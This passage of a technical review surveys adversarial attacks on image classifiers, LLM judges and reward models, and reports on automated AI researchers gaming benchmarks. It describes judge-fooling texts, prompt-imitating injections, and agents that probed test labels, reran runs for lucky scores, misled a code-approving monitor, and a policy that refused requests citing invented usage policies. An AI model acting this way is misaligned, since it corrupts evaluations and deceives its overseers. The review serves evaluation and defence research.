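Even the combined figure is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. K-winners-take-all kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under the tailored attack, although the two tests may have used different trained versions. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, also accepts results from stronger and adaptive attacks. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table in Carlini's *Initial Query*, the top model, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 71.07% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.27%.

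### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no allowed change can alter the label. For the two-pixel classifier, whose weights are 3 and −2, the lowest score within the limit is 0.20 − 5ε. At ε = 0.03, this is 0.05, so no attack, known or unknown, can succeed. At ε = 0.05, it is −0.05, and PGD has already found a change that alters the label.

Calculating the exact worst case is rarely possible for deep networks. As Uesato and colleagues explain, certification methods usually solve an easier problem whose answer is guaranteed to be at least as bad as the true worst case. These methods may therefore fail to certify an image that is safe. A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, so the true value lies between the two.

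Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had a certified accuracy of at least 93.32% under attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 points. The original paper's figure of 96.38%, also based on an attack, was too high.

Certificates work only for a set of inputs that someone can define mathematically, such as all images within ε of a given photograph. They don't cover a rotated image or a new photograph unless the definition includes it. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were large. RobustBench ranks models by how well they do against attacks, and refers readers interested in certified methods to other work. Certificates are therefore most useful for testing classifiers against small, numerical changes to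 their inputs. No one has a comparable mathematical definition of all the bad answers that a reward model might overrate.

### What carries over to reward models and judges

Published defenses for language models have fared much like those for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve of them. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

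The same caution applies to safety metrics. If a search finds no exploits in a reward model, the model may be accurate or the search may be poor. A tester should run several kinds of search, count a prompt as a failure if any of them finds an exploit, and design a new attack whenever the metric changes. One of the searches can be best-of-n sampling. If it finds exploits that a more elaborate search missed with the same number of queries, the tester should fix the elaborate search.

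A search can also miss a judge's errors, as gradient attacks miss a classifier's errors when its gradients are obfuscated. A judge that outputs only yes or no gives the same verdict to a nearly convincing bad answer and a hopeless one, so the search has no signal about which to improve. If the tester can read the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", that may provide the missing signal. A judge whose verdict varies between runs has the same weakness as the randomized digit classifier, because an optimizer can resubmit a bad answer until it passes.

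Gradients are less reliable for attacking text than images. A pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.47, but there is no word 3% of the way from "safe" to "unsafe". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a gradient can show how to change those numbers. But the new numbers usually don't match any real token, and switching to the nearest one may undo the gain. Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable in 2025. A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a reward model than for an image classifier.

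Sampling is also stronger for text than the pixel calculation suggests. Random pixel changes mostly cancel out, whereas a base policy produces coherent answers that differ in length, tone and accuracy, and the metric may score some of these differences wrongly. The improvement from adversarial search over best-of-n therefore has to be measured for each metric.

The largest difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on reward models is that limiting the size of an edit to text does not keep its correct label fixed. Adding the word "not" can turn safe advice into dangerous advice, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged. A small change to an image leaves its original label correct, so researchers can count successful attacks on an image classifier without relabeling. For a reward model, they need a new gold measurement of each suspected exploit. Otherwise,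 they may count good answers as exploits when the search's edits happen to improve them.

The small-change rule also limits the search to a region around each image. But a reward model will score any string of text, including nonsense that no policy would produce, so testers have to decide which outputs count before they can interpret a failure rate.

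## Searches for errors in language-model judges

A judge is open to some attacks that a reward model is not, because it receives its grading instructions as text, in the same prompt as the question and the answer. An answer can therefore contain text that looks like part of the instructions, and the judge may follow it.

A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as headings, bullet points and the order of two answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to favor the answer shown first, Llama-3-70B tended to favor the one shown last, and the smaller Llama-3-8B had little preference.

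Many judges are commercial models that testers can query but not inspect, so testers cannot compute their gradients. If the service returns the probability of each possible score, a tester can average the scores, weighted by probability. A judge that gives a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4 has an expected score of 3.4, and a search can detect small changes in that number. If the service returns only the final verdict, the tester can search for exploits in a similar open model and try them on the commercial judge.

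Testers can look for a judge's errors with a fixed list of known weaknesses, with changes that should not affect the verdict, or with an optimized search. A fixed list takes the least effort but covers only errors that someone has already noticed. The second method can show how much a judge relies on a particular feature, but the tester has to choose the feature in advance. An optimized search can find errors that nobody expected, but it needs many more queries.

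### Fixed lists of empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a serious weakness in a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, by accident while using it to train a policy. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and output yes or no. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock openings that introduced a solution without giving one, but the judge kept marking them correct.

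The researchers then compiled ten empty responses, including stock openings, single punctuation marks and a blank space. They submitted each one as the answer to questions from five datasets. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of response and dataset. It also shows the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of ordinary answers.

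| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False positives, average | False positives, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
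| The same, with added empty answers | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate at judging ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty ones more than four times as often. Acceptance rates also varied by subject, with Claude 4 Sonnet accepting 0.7% of the empty responses on a dataset of mixed subjects and 28.2% on competition mathematics.

To fix the weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it incorrect. They trained a new judge on these examples and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. Training on the ordinary answers alone reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the one-sentence examples helped more in the worst case, where it cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human graders barely changed.

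None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the repair also worked on empty responses that the judge had not seen in training. But a fixed list cannot show whether a search would find other responses that fool the new judge. The list was also incomplete. When the researchers searched for phrases similar in meaning to those on the list, they found one that GPT-4o accepted for 16.1% of a set of school mathematics problems.

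### Changes that should not alter the verdict

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents the Evaluator Stress Test, which is meant to detect outputs that raise a judge's score without being better. It is based on the idea that turning a paragraph into bullet points should not change its grade much. The test makes five versions of an output that change the format but keep the content, with the length kept within 5%, and five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. Automatic checks discard versions whose meaning has changed too much.

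Let F be the average drop in the judge's score after the format changes, and C the average drop after the content changes. The test calculates

G = F / (F + C)

and flags the output if G is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6. In one of their examples, a clear summary scored 8.1 out of 10 with the judge and 7.9 with people. F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was about 0.35 and the summary passed. A repetitive summary full of headers and bullet points scored 8.2 with the judge but only 5.1 with people. F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, because the judge preferred the reworded versions. The formula then gives about 1.6, although the paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1. The ratio is also unreliable when both drops are tiny, since small random differences then decide the result.

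Akter and colleagues trained Llama-3 models on four tasks, with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge, and had people label 1,200 pairs of responses. They combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores and one that detects correct answers with invalid reasoning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the system's precision was 74.2% (the share of flagged outputs that were real cases of gaming) and its recall was 78.6% (the share of all such cases that it caught). Elsewhere, the paper gives 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full system.

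F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.734 for the full system, 0.694 without the stress test and 0.534 for a detector that used only length. The system typically gave a warning three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. The researchers also had the system intervene when it detected gaming, by lowering the scores of suspicious outputs, switching judges or filtering the training data. The trained models' win rate with human raters rose from 52.1% to 60.4%.

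The stress test missed most exploits that don't depend on format. It caught only 14.2% of confident false claims, 11.7% of answers that flattered the user and 18.3% of invented citations. The correlation detector caught 67% to 71% of these. When Akter and colleagues tested outputs designed by someone who knew how the system worked and was trying to evade it, precision fell to 65.9%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real exploits, so it doesn't measure how many exploits got through.

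### Optimized search in 2024

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. They built the phrase one word at a time, choosing at each step the word that most increased the average score. The search used FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, as the judge, with only 40 summaries for one task and 24 dialogue responses for the other. They then added the phrases to new texts and gave those texts to other judges.

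Phrases found this way made Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 give the maximum score regardless of the text. Five tokens were enough to raise scores greatly. Choosing the words with a gradient method worked less well than the simple search, which fits the difficulty of using gradients on text. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool than judges that scored one text at a time. Each pair was compared in both orders and the results were averaged, so a phrase had to work in both positions.

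Later that year, Zheng and colleagues showed that comparison judges could fail badly too. They submitted "null models", which return the same text for every question, to three automatic benchmarks. A constant text cannot answer 805 different instructions, so every win was an exploit and the researchers needed no human labels. They could query the judge during the search, but they did not use the benchmark questions or have access to the judge's parameters.

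They tried three kinds of text on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The first urged the judge to rate it highly. The second, built by hand, imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, and the third added a prefix found by random search. The table shows win rates after the benchmark's correction for length.

| Judge | Persuasive text | Hand-built text | With random search |
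|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | under 1% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 2.9% | 95.4% |

The best verified model on the benchmark had a win rate of 57.5%. A tester who tried only persuasive text would have concluded that the GPT-4 judge was robust, and one who tried only the hand-built text would have concluded the same about both Llama judges. Measuring agreement with human raters would not have revealed the weakness either. Llama-3-70B and a GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of raters at similar rates (68.8% and 69.2%), but the hand-built text almost always failed against Llama-3-70B and usually won against the GPT-4 judge.

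The search against the Llama judges ran for 8,192 steps, compared with 384 for GPT-4, so the higher final win rates against them don't mean they were easier to fool with equal effort. All the experiments took only a few hours on eight A100 processors. Because the attack texts were short, the benchmark's correction for length raised the hand-built text's win rate against GPT-4 from 59.5% to 76.8%.

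Two simple defenses failed. The first kept the judge's prompt secret and published only a paraphrase, but text optimized on paraphrases still won 92.1% of the time under the original prompt. The second rejected text to which a language model assigned too low a probability. Raina and colleagues had some success with such a filter, but Zheng and colleagues' hand-built text passed one set to admit all of GPT-4's normal answers.

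### Finding and repairing gaps in a rubric

Some judges grade with a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria written for one question. The score is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. If the only criterion for a question about the capital of France is that the answer names Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. This error comes from the rubric, so using a better model as the judge would not necessarily correct it.

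Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats the following steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer intended to meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect.
2. A verifier grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, checks whether the defect is real and serious.
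3. A repair agent revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, in which the better answer should score higher. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

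| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly by the model | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate defect and no confirmation | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The version without deliberate defects resembles ordinary optimization because it aims only for full marks. RubricArmor scored 4.3 points higher than this version, which suggests that deliberately looking for bad answers helps, although some of the gain may come from the confirmation step. Confirmation seems important because repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalize good answers. On one set, the version that only described defects scored 69.1%, below the original rubrics' 74.7%. The improvement did not come from much longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria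 rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with the rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the smallest model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. They call these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but GPT-4.1 graded the tests, so the gains could partly reflect its errors.

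The attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer all run on the same language model. The quality judge does not see the rubric, but it may miss the same flaws as the attacker, just as Adv-RM's two reward models can share errors. More than half of the rubrics met the three-round stopping rule, but a different attacker might still find gaps in them.

### Direct scores and written reasoning

Attackers have fooled judges as well as scalar reward models, the latter in Adv-RM and the TOMPA attack of Zhang and colleagues. The success rates are not comparable because the experiments used different prompts, search budgets and definitions of success. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b,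 which served as the gold measurement. Some of the small models output a score directly, much as a reward model does, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

After this training, both types of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed set of answers. However, policies trained against the direct scorers, which had up to 14 billion parameters, showed the usual overoptimization. A policy trained against a reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters got high scores from both that judge and the gold judge.

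The policy had learned to refuse requests, justify each refusal with an invented usage policy and declare the refusal appropriate. The judge's prompt already included a rule and formatting safeguards against manipulative outputs, added because such outputs had appeared in early trials. The policy started from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model than the gold judge. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1.

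The reasoning judge had therefore led the policy to exploits that also worked on the gold judge and GPT-4.1, rather than preventing exploits. The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and the result depended on this. They may have copied some of its weaknesses along with its standards. They also needed a lot of computing power. Hosting the judge took 32 A100 processors, as many as training the policy, for about 120 hours.

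### Whether stronger judges are harder to fool

More capable judges have not always been harder to fool. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) applied 15 kinds of attack to 10 judge models and found no model family that was consistently robust. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, o1 had the lowest average false-positive rate among the general-purpose models, but Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy, and the rates rose at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts barely agreed with human graders'.

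Larger judges may be easier to fool because they are better at following instructions, including those hidden in an answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest this to explain why their hand-built text worked on GPT-4 but not on the Llama models. The difference was smaller in the Evaluator Stress Test experiments, where GPT-4's gaming rates were 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher than Llama-3-70B's on every task.

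The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes another possible reason. Judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the given answer, and larger models do this more. Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. When they removed the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, the model's false-positive rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero, but on a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

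Asking a judge to reason step by step did not reliably reduce false positives. Zhao and colleagues combined step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the rate on school mathematics rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

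## Automated researchers as the optimizer

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes a method, writes the code for it, runs an experiment, reads the score and decides what to try next. In simpler searches, a person makes most of these choices in advance. Best-of-n selection only changes which sample the tester keeps, a gradient attack only changes the input, and reinforcement learning changes an attacker's parameters by a fixed rule. An automated researcher can change its method during the search, for example by switching to random search if gradients give no useful signal, or by building a different dataset if its training data doesn't raise the score.

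An agent that runs experiments can also find faults in the evaluation around a metric. The score depends on the test examples, the random seeds used in training, the scoring code and the rules for accepting an entry. The agent can exploit a weakness in any of these to raise the score without improving the result. The output being tested is usually a trained model or a set of predictions rather than a single reply, so the exploit usually takes that form too.

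### Automated attack design for image classifiers

Before language models could do this kind of work, researchers automated part of it with a fixed set of choices. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a tool that assembles attacks from parts of known ones, which experts had done by hand for each new defense. The tool chooses an attack algorithm and its settings, a loss, and a change to the network, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. It changes only a copy of the network, and an attack succeeds only if the resulting image also fools the original.

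The tool first finds the network change that works best with a standard attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images and keeps the best quarter. It repeats this step with twice as many images each round until one attack remains. Next it looks for a second attack that works on the images the first one failed on, and then for a third.

Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defenses and compared it with AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks. For 10 defenses, it found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images. For the rest, it did about as well and was usually faster. On five leading models that relied on adversarial training, the two results differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. That agreement suggests the measured accuracies were nearly right but doesn't prove it, because every attack the tool found for these models was a variation on one already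 in AutoAttack.

The results depended heavily on the search budget. A classifier with a built-in detector kept 77.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 39.5% when the tool could combine three attacks, and 26.9% when it could combine eight. The designers' own attack, combined with others that use no gradients, had left 31.6%, so the tool did worse than the human experts with three attacks and better with eight. Another defense kept 63.6% under the tool's normal limit of at most 3 seconds per image for each attack, but only 17.7% when the limit was 30 seconds.

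The tool could sometimes make up for a missing part. Tramèr and colleagues had broken the k-winners-take-all defense with gradient averaging. When Yao and colleagues removed that technique from the tool's options, the tool found another attack that reduced the defense's accuracy to 2.31%, nearly as low as the original 0.16%. But it could not invent new parts, and in 2021 Yao and colleagues thought that discovering truly new attacks was out of reach for full automation.

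### Agents that read papers and write attacks

An agent that writes its own code isn't limited to a fixed list of attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could attack image defenses without human help. The agent receives the paper and code for a defense and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. A computer can check the result by running the classifier on the images.

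The benchmark has 51 defenses from published research code and 24 from a self-study course whose writers had rewritten them to be easy to analyze. The table shows how often two agents succeeded.

| Agent | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on course exercises (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 75% | 13% |
| Best on research code | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did best on the exercises was the weaker one on research code, so success on tidy problems was a poor guide to how well it could search elsewhere. Research code is often badly documented and depends on outdated software. Carlini and colleagues themselves could not get most of the candidate defenses to run after a few hours' work. Giving the agents a published paper on how to break a defense did not significantly improve their success rate, which suggests that they had trouble turning a known idea into a working attack. Such an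 agent may therefore find no exploits in a metric because the metric's code is hard to work with.

These scores come from models several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current agents. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, mostly by recombining existing ideas, produced algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones at attacking language models.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

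Agents can also search for training methods that score better on a benchmark. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

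The student is the strong model after training, the teacher is the weak model, and the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 75% right, the PGR is 0.75. On the main task, the models predicted which of two chat replies people preferred, as a reward model does.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They worked in parallel and shared their findings in a forum, using about 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000 in total. They did better when each started from a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these, they soon converged on a few kinds of method.

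The comparison favors the agents in two ways. They could invent new methods, whereas the people tuned existing ones, and they could submit entries to the test scorer as often as they liked. The best of many scores on one test set is likely to be too high, so results on other datasets are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The researchers had adjusted its settings for the new tasks but not the method itself. Another of the agents' leading methods reached 0.75 on math but made the model worse at coding.

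Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

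The tested method starts from the strong model's own preference between two replies, which was too weak on the production data to correct many labels. The researchers measured this preference only with a simple request for a one-token answer, and they suspect a better measurement would have helped. Even so, the result shows how a method can depend on features of the models and data used to develop it.

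### Gaming that the researchers had not foreseen

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In math, the most common answer to a question was often the correct one, so an agent could ignore the teacher and choose that answer.
- In coding, agents ran tests on the proposed solutions to learn which were correct. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were right more often.
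- An agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next model.
- Agents changed their prediction for a single test example and checked whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct label.

The last method lets an agent with unlimited submissions learn every label in a test set, even though the scorer returns only one number each time. On a test of 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, this would take one initial submission and 1,000 more, each changing one answer. The agents used the method on the five examples they were least sure about.

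None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, although they had worked hard to prevent gaming. They had taken coding solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would affect the results, but this mixture gave the agents clues about which model wrote each solution. When the researchers fixed one fault, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about 10 over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

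Some shortcuts also passed tests on unfamiliar data. The math and coding tests included questions from harder sources than the training data, but methods that exploited patterns in the datasets still worked on them. Harder questions don't expose a shortcut if the researchers built the training and test sets the same way. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

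### Ten failures and several metrics

A second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, blocked several of these routes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. The behaviors included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The agents submitted trained models rather than predictions and never saw the test examples, so they could not recover labels by changing one answer at a time.

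A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for each method before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or a more capable model's answers. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its score, so they could not adjust the description to fit the result.

Each behavior had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the scorer calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 53%. This gave the agents a reason to improve the model's score on every benchmark.

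Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,601 methods in all, although the counts in their chart of the main runs add up to 1,660.

The gains also appeared in tests that the agents had not optimized for. Each of the ten behaviors had a separate benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to test further, so the later tests are more independent evidence. One of these tests used an auditing tool called Petri, in which a language model invented new conversations to provoke the bad behavior and a judge rated the worst response. The chosen methods did better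 than the untrained models for almost every behavior and conversation length. They also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so it needs a statistical correction.

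For two of the behaviors, the researchers compared benchmark scores with audit scores for methods at different positions on the leaderboard. The audit used a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

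Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. The winner for deception scored slightly worse than the middle method, but the difference was well within the margin of error. This pattern resembles the flat stretch near the peak of the gold score under best-of-n. Four methods for each behavior are too few to tell whether the audit score had stopped improving or was still improving slowly. The audit also isn't a gold measurement, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them.

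In a separate experiment closer to production, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and closed 65% of that model's gap on all ten behaviors together. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment was much more successful than the production test in April, but the agent had optimized for the same kind of Petri audit that was used for the final score. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a general improvement than the results on hidden benchmarks in the main experiment.

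### When only one benchmark counts

The improvements depended on optimizing for several benchmarks. In one experiment, a team of agents scored on only one benchmark tried to make a model resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material the model is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second. On a third, the result was −11.9%, meaning the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

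The researchers repeated this test on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark. The best method of a typical agent closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three measures the team had not optimized, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

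A jailbreak benchmark by itself rewards excessive refusal, because a model that answers nothing never helps with a harmful request. The researchers separately checked whether models refused harmless requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model scored 0.06 for answering harmless requests, when the required minimum was 0.58. Without the check, the agents' search would have favored such models.

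### Noise and loose checks as targets

An agent can exploit a noisy benchmark, such as one scored by a judge whose verdict varies between runs, by resubmitting the same entry and keeping the best score. If repeated tests of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will average about 3 points above the method's true score.

After the August runs, another monitor read the agents' actions and reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten methods used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some methods fell into more than one category.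 Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked well. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a winner.

Another problem is that a check with a wide margin of error can miss real losses in ability. The researchers tested general ability with three benchmarks, covering knowledge, math and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts, which gives each score a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. The intervals separate only when the score drops by about twice that much, and Chen and colleagues put the smallest detectable drop at roughly 11 to 13 points.

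Instruction-following fell for the winning method on all ten behaviors. On five, including deception and jailbreaks, it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points, and every method passed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise should also have produced some increases. The runs were not fully independent, since some shared a starting model and all used the same prompts, but ten drops out of ten are still evidence of a real decline.

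The agents probably did not set out to use this margin, since 63% of their methods included a step meant to preserve the model's general ability. But a method that gained safety and lost 10 points of instruction-following ranked above one that gained slightly less safety and lost none, so the selection favored methods whose losses the check could not detect. Using four times as many prompts would halve the margin of error and allow the check to detect drops of about 6 points.

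Two longer runs show more directly how a search stress-tests a check. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. Both groups tried to improve ten safety ratings at once without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The table compares the best accepted model with the highest-scoring model that the checks rejected.

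| Model size | Best accepted score | Best rejected score | Rejections involving over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 21.6 | 48.0 | 69 of 73 |
| 72 billion | 38.7 | 54.4 | 84 of 90 |

Both winners only just passed the refusal check. The lower end of the confidence interval was exactly at the limit for the 32-billion-parameter winner and 0.001 below it for the 72-billion-parameter winner. With a looser limit, the search would therefore probably have chosen a model that scored higher on safety and refused more harmless requests.

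### Cooperative agents and the worst case

The August results suggest that several metrics, backed by hidden benchmarks and side-effect checks, can withstand hundreds of attempts by a capable optimizer. The tests with a single benchmark strengthen this conclusion because they used the same kind of agent under similar rules, yet the gains did not carry over. The agents' good behavior alone therefore cannot explain the success with several benchmarks. However, these tests covered only two of the ten behaviors.

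The agents searched less widely than the number of methods suggests. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used some form of preference training. When the researchers gave five agents different human ideas about jailbreaks, they at first explored more widely than a team with one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents could therefore have missed an exploit that required an unusual training method, even after 1,601 attempts.

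The agents were also asked to fix a behavior, not to find a method that scores well without fixing it. Chen and colleagues write that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and that a more determined one could manipulate the evaluation, select lucky runs or tamper with the scoring. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where some stated their plans openly. An agent that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch. The 2.4% covers only detected cheating, so the true rate may be higher. The study therefore tests the metrics against mostly cooperative agents, which is not the worst case.

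A harsher experiment would reward the agents for methods that do well on the visible benchmarks and badly on a hidden one. The agents would need feedback from the hidden benchmark to learn which methods do this, so that benchmark would become part of what they optimize, and the researchers would need another one to confirm the exploits.

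## Matching the search to the optimizer the metric will face

The main objection to adversarial search is that it can find exploits, such as TOMPA's scrambled text, that no training run or deployed system would reach. Developers who fix these failures, or reject a metric because of them, may gain nothing in practice.

### When an exploit is out of reach

A short calculation shows when training would favor an improbable exploit. Suppose training maximizes the metric's score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The ideal policy for this objective multiplies each output's base probability by e^(M/β), where M is the score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all ordinary outputs have the same score and one exploit y scores Δ points higher, the exploit becomes the usual output when

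Δ/β > log(1/p(y)).

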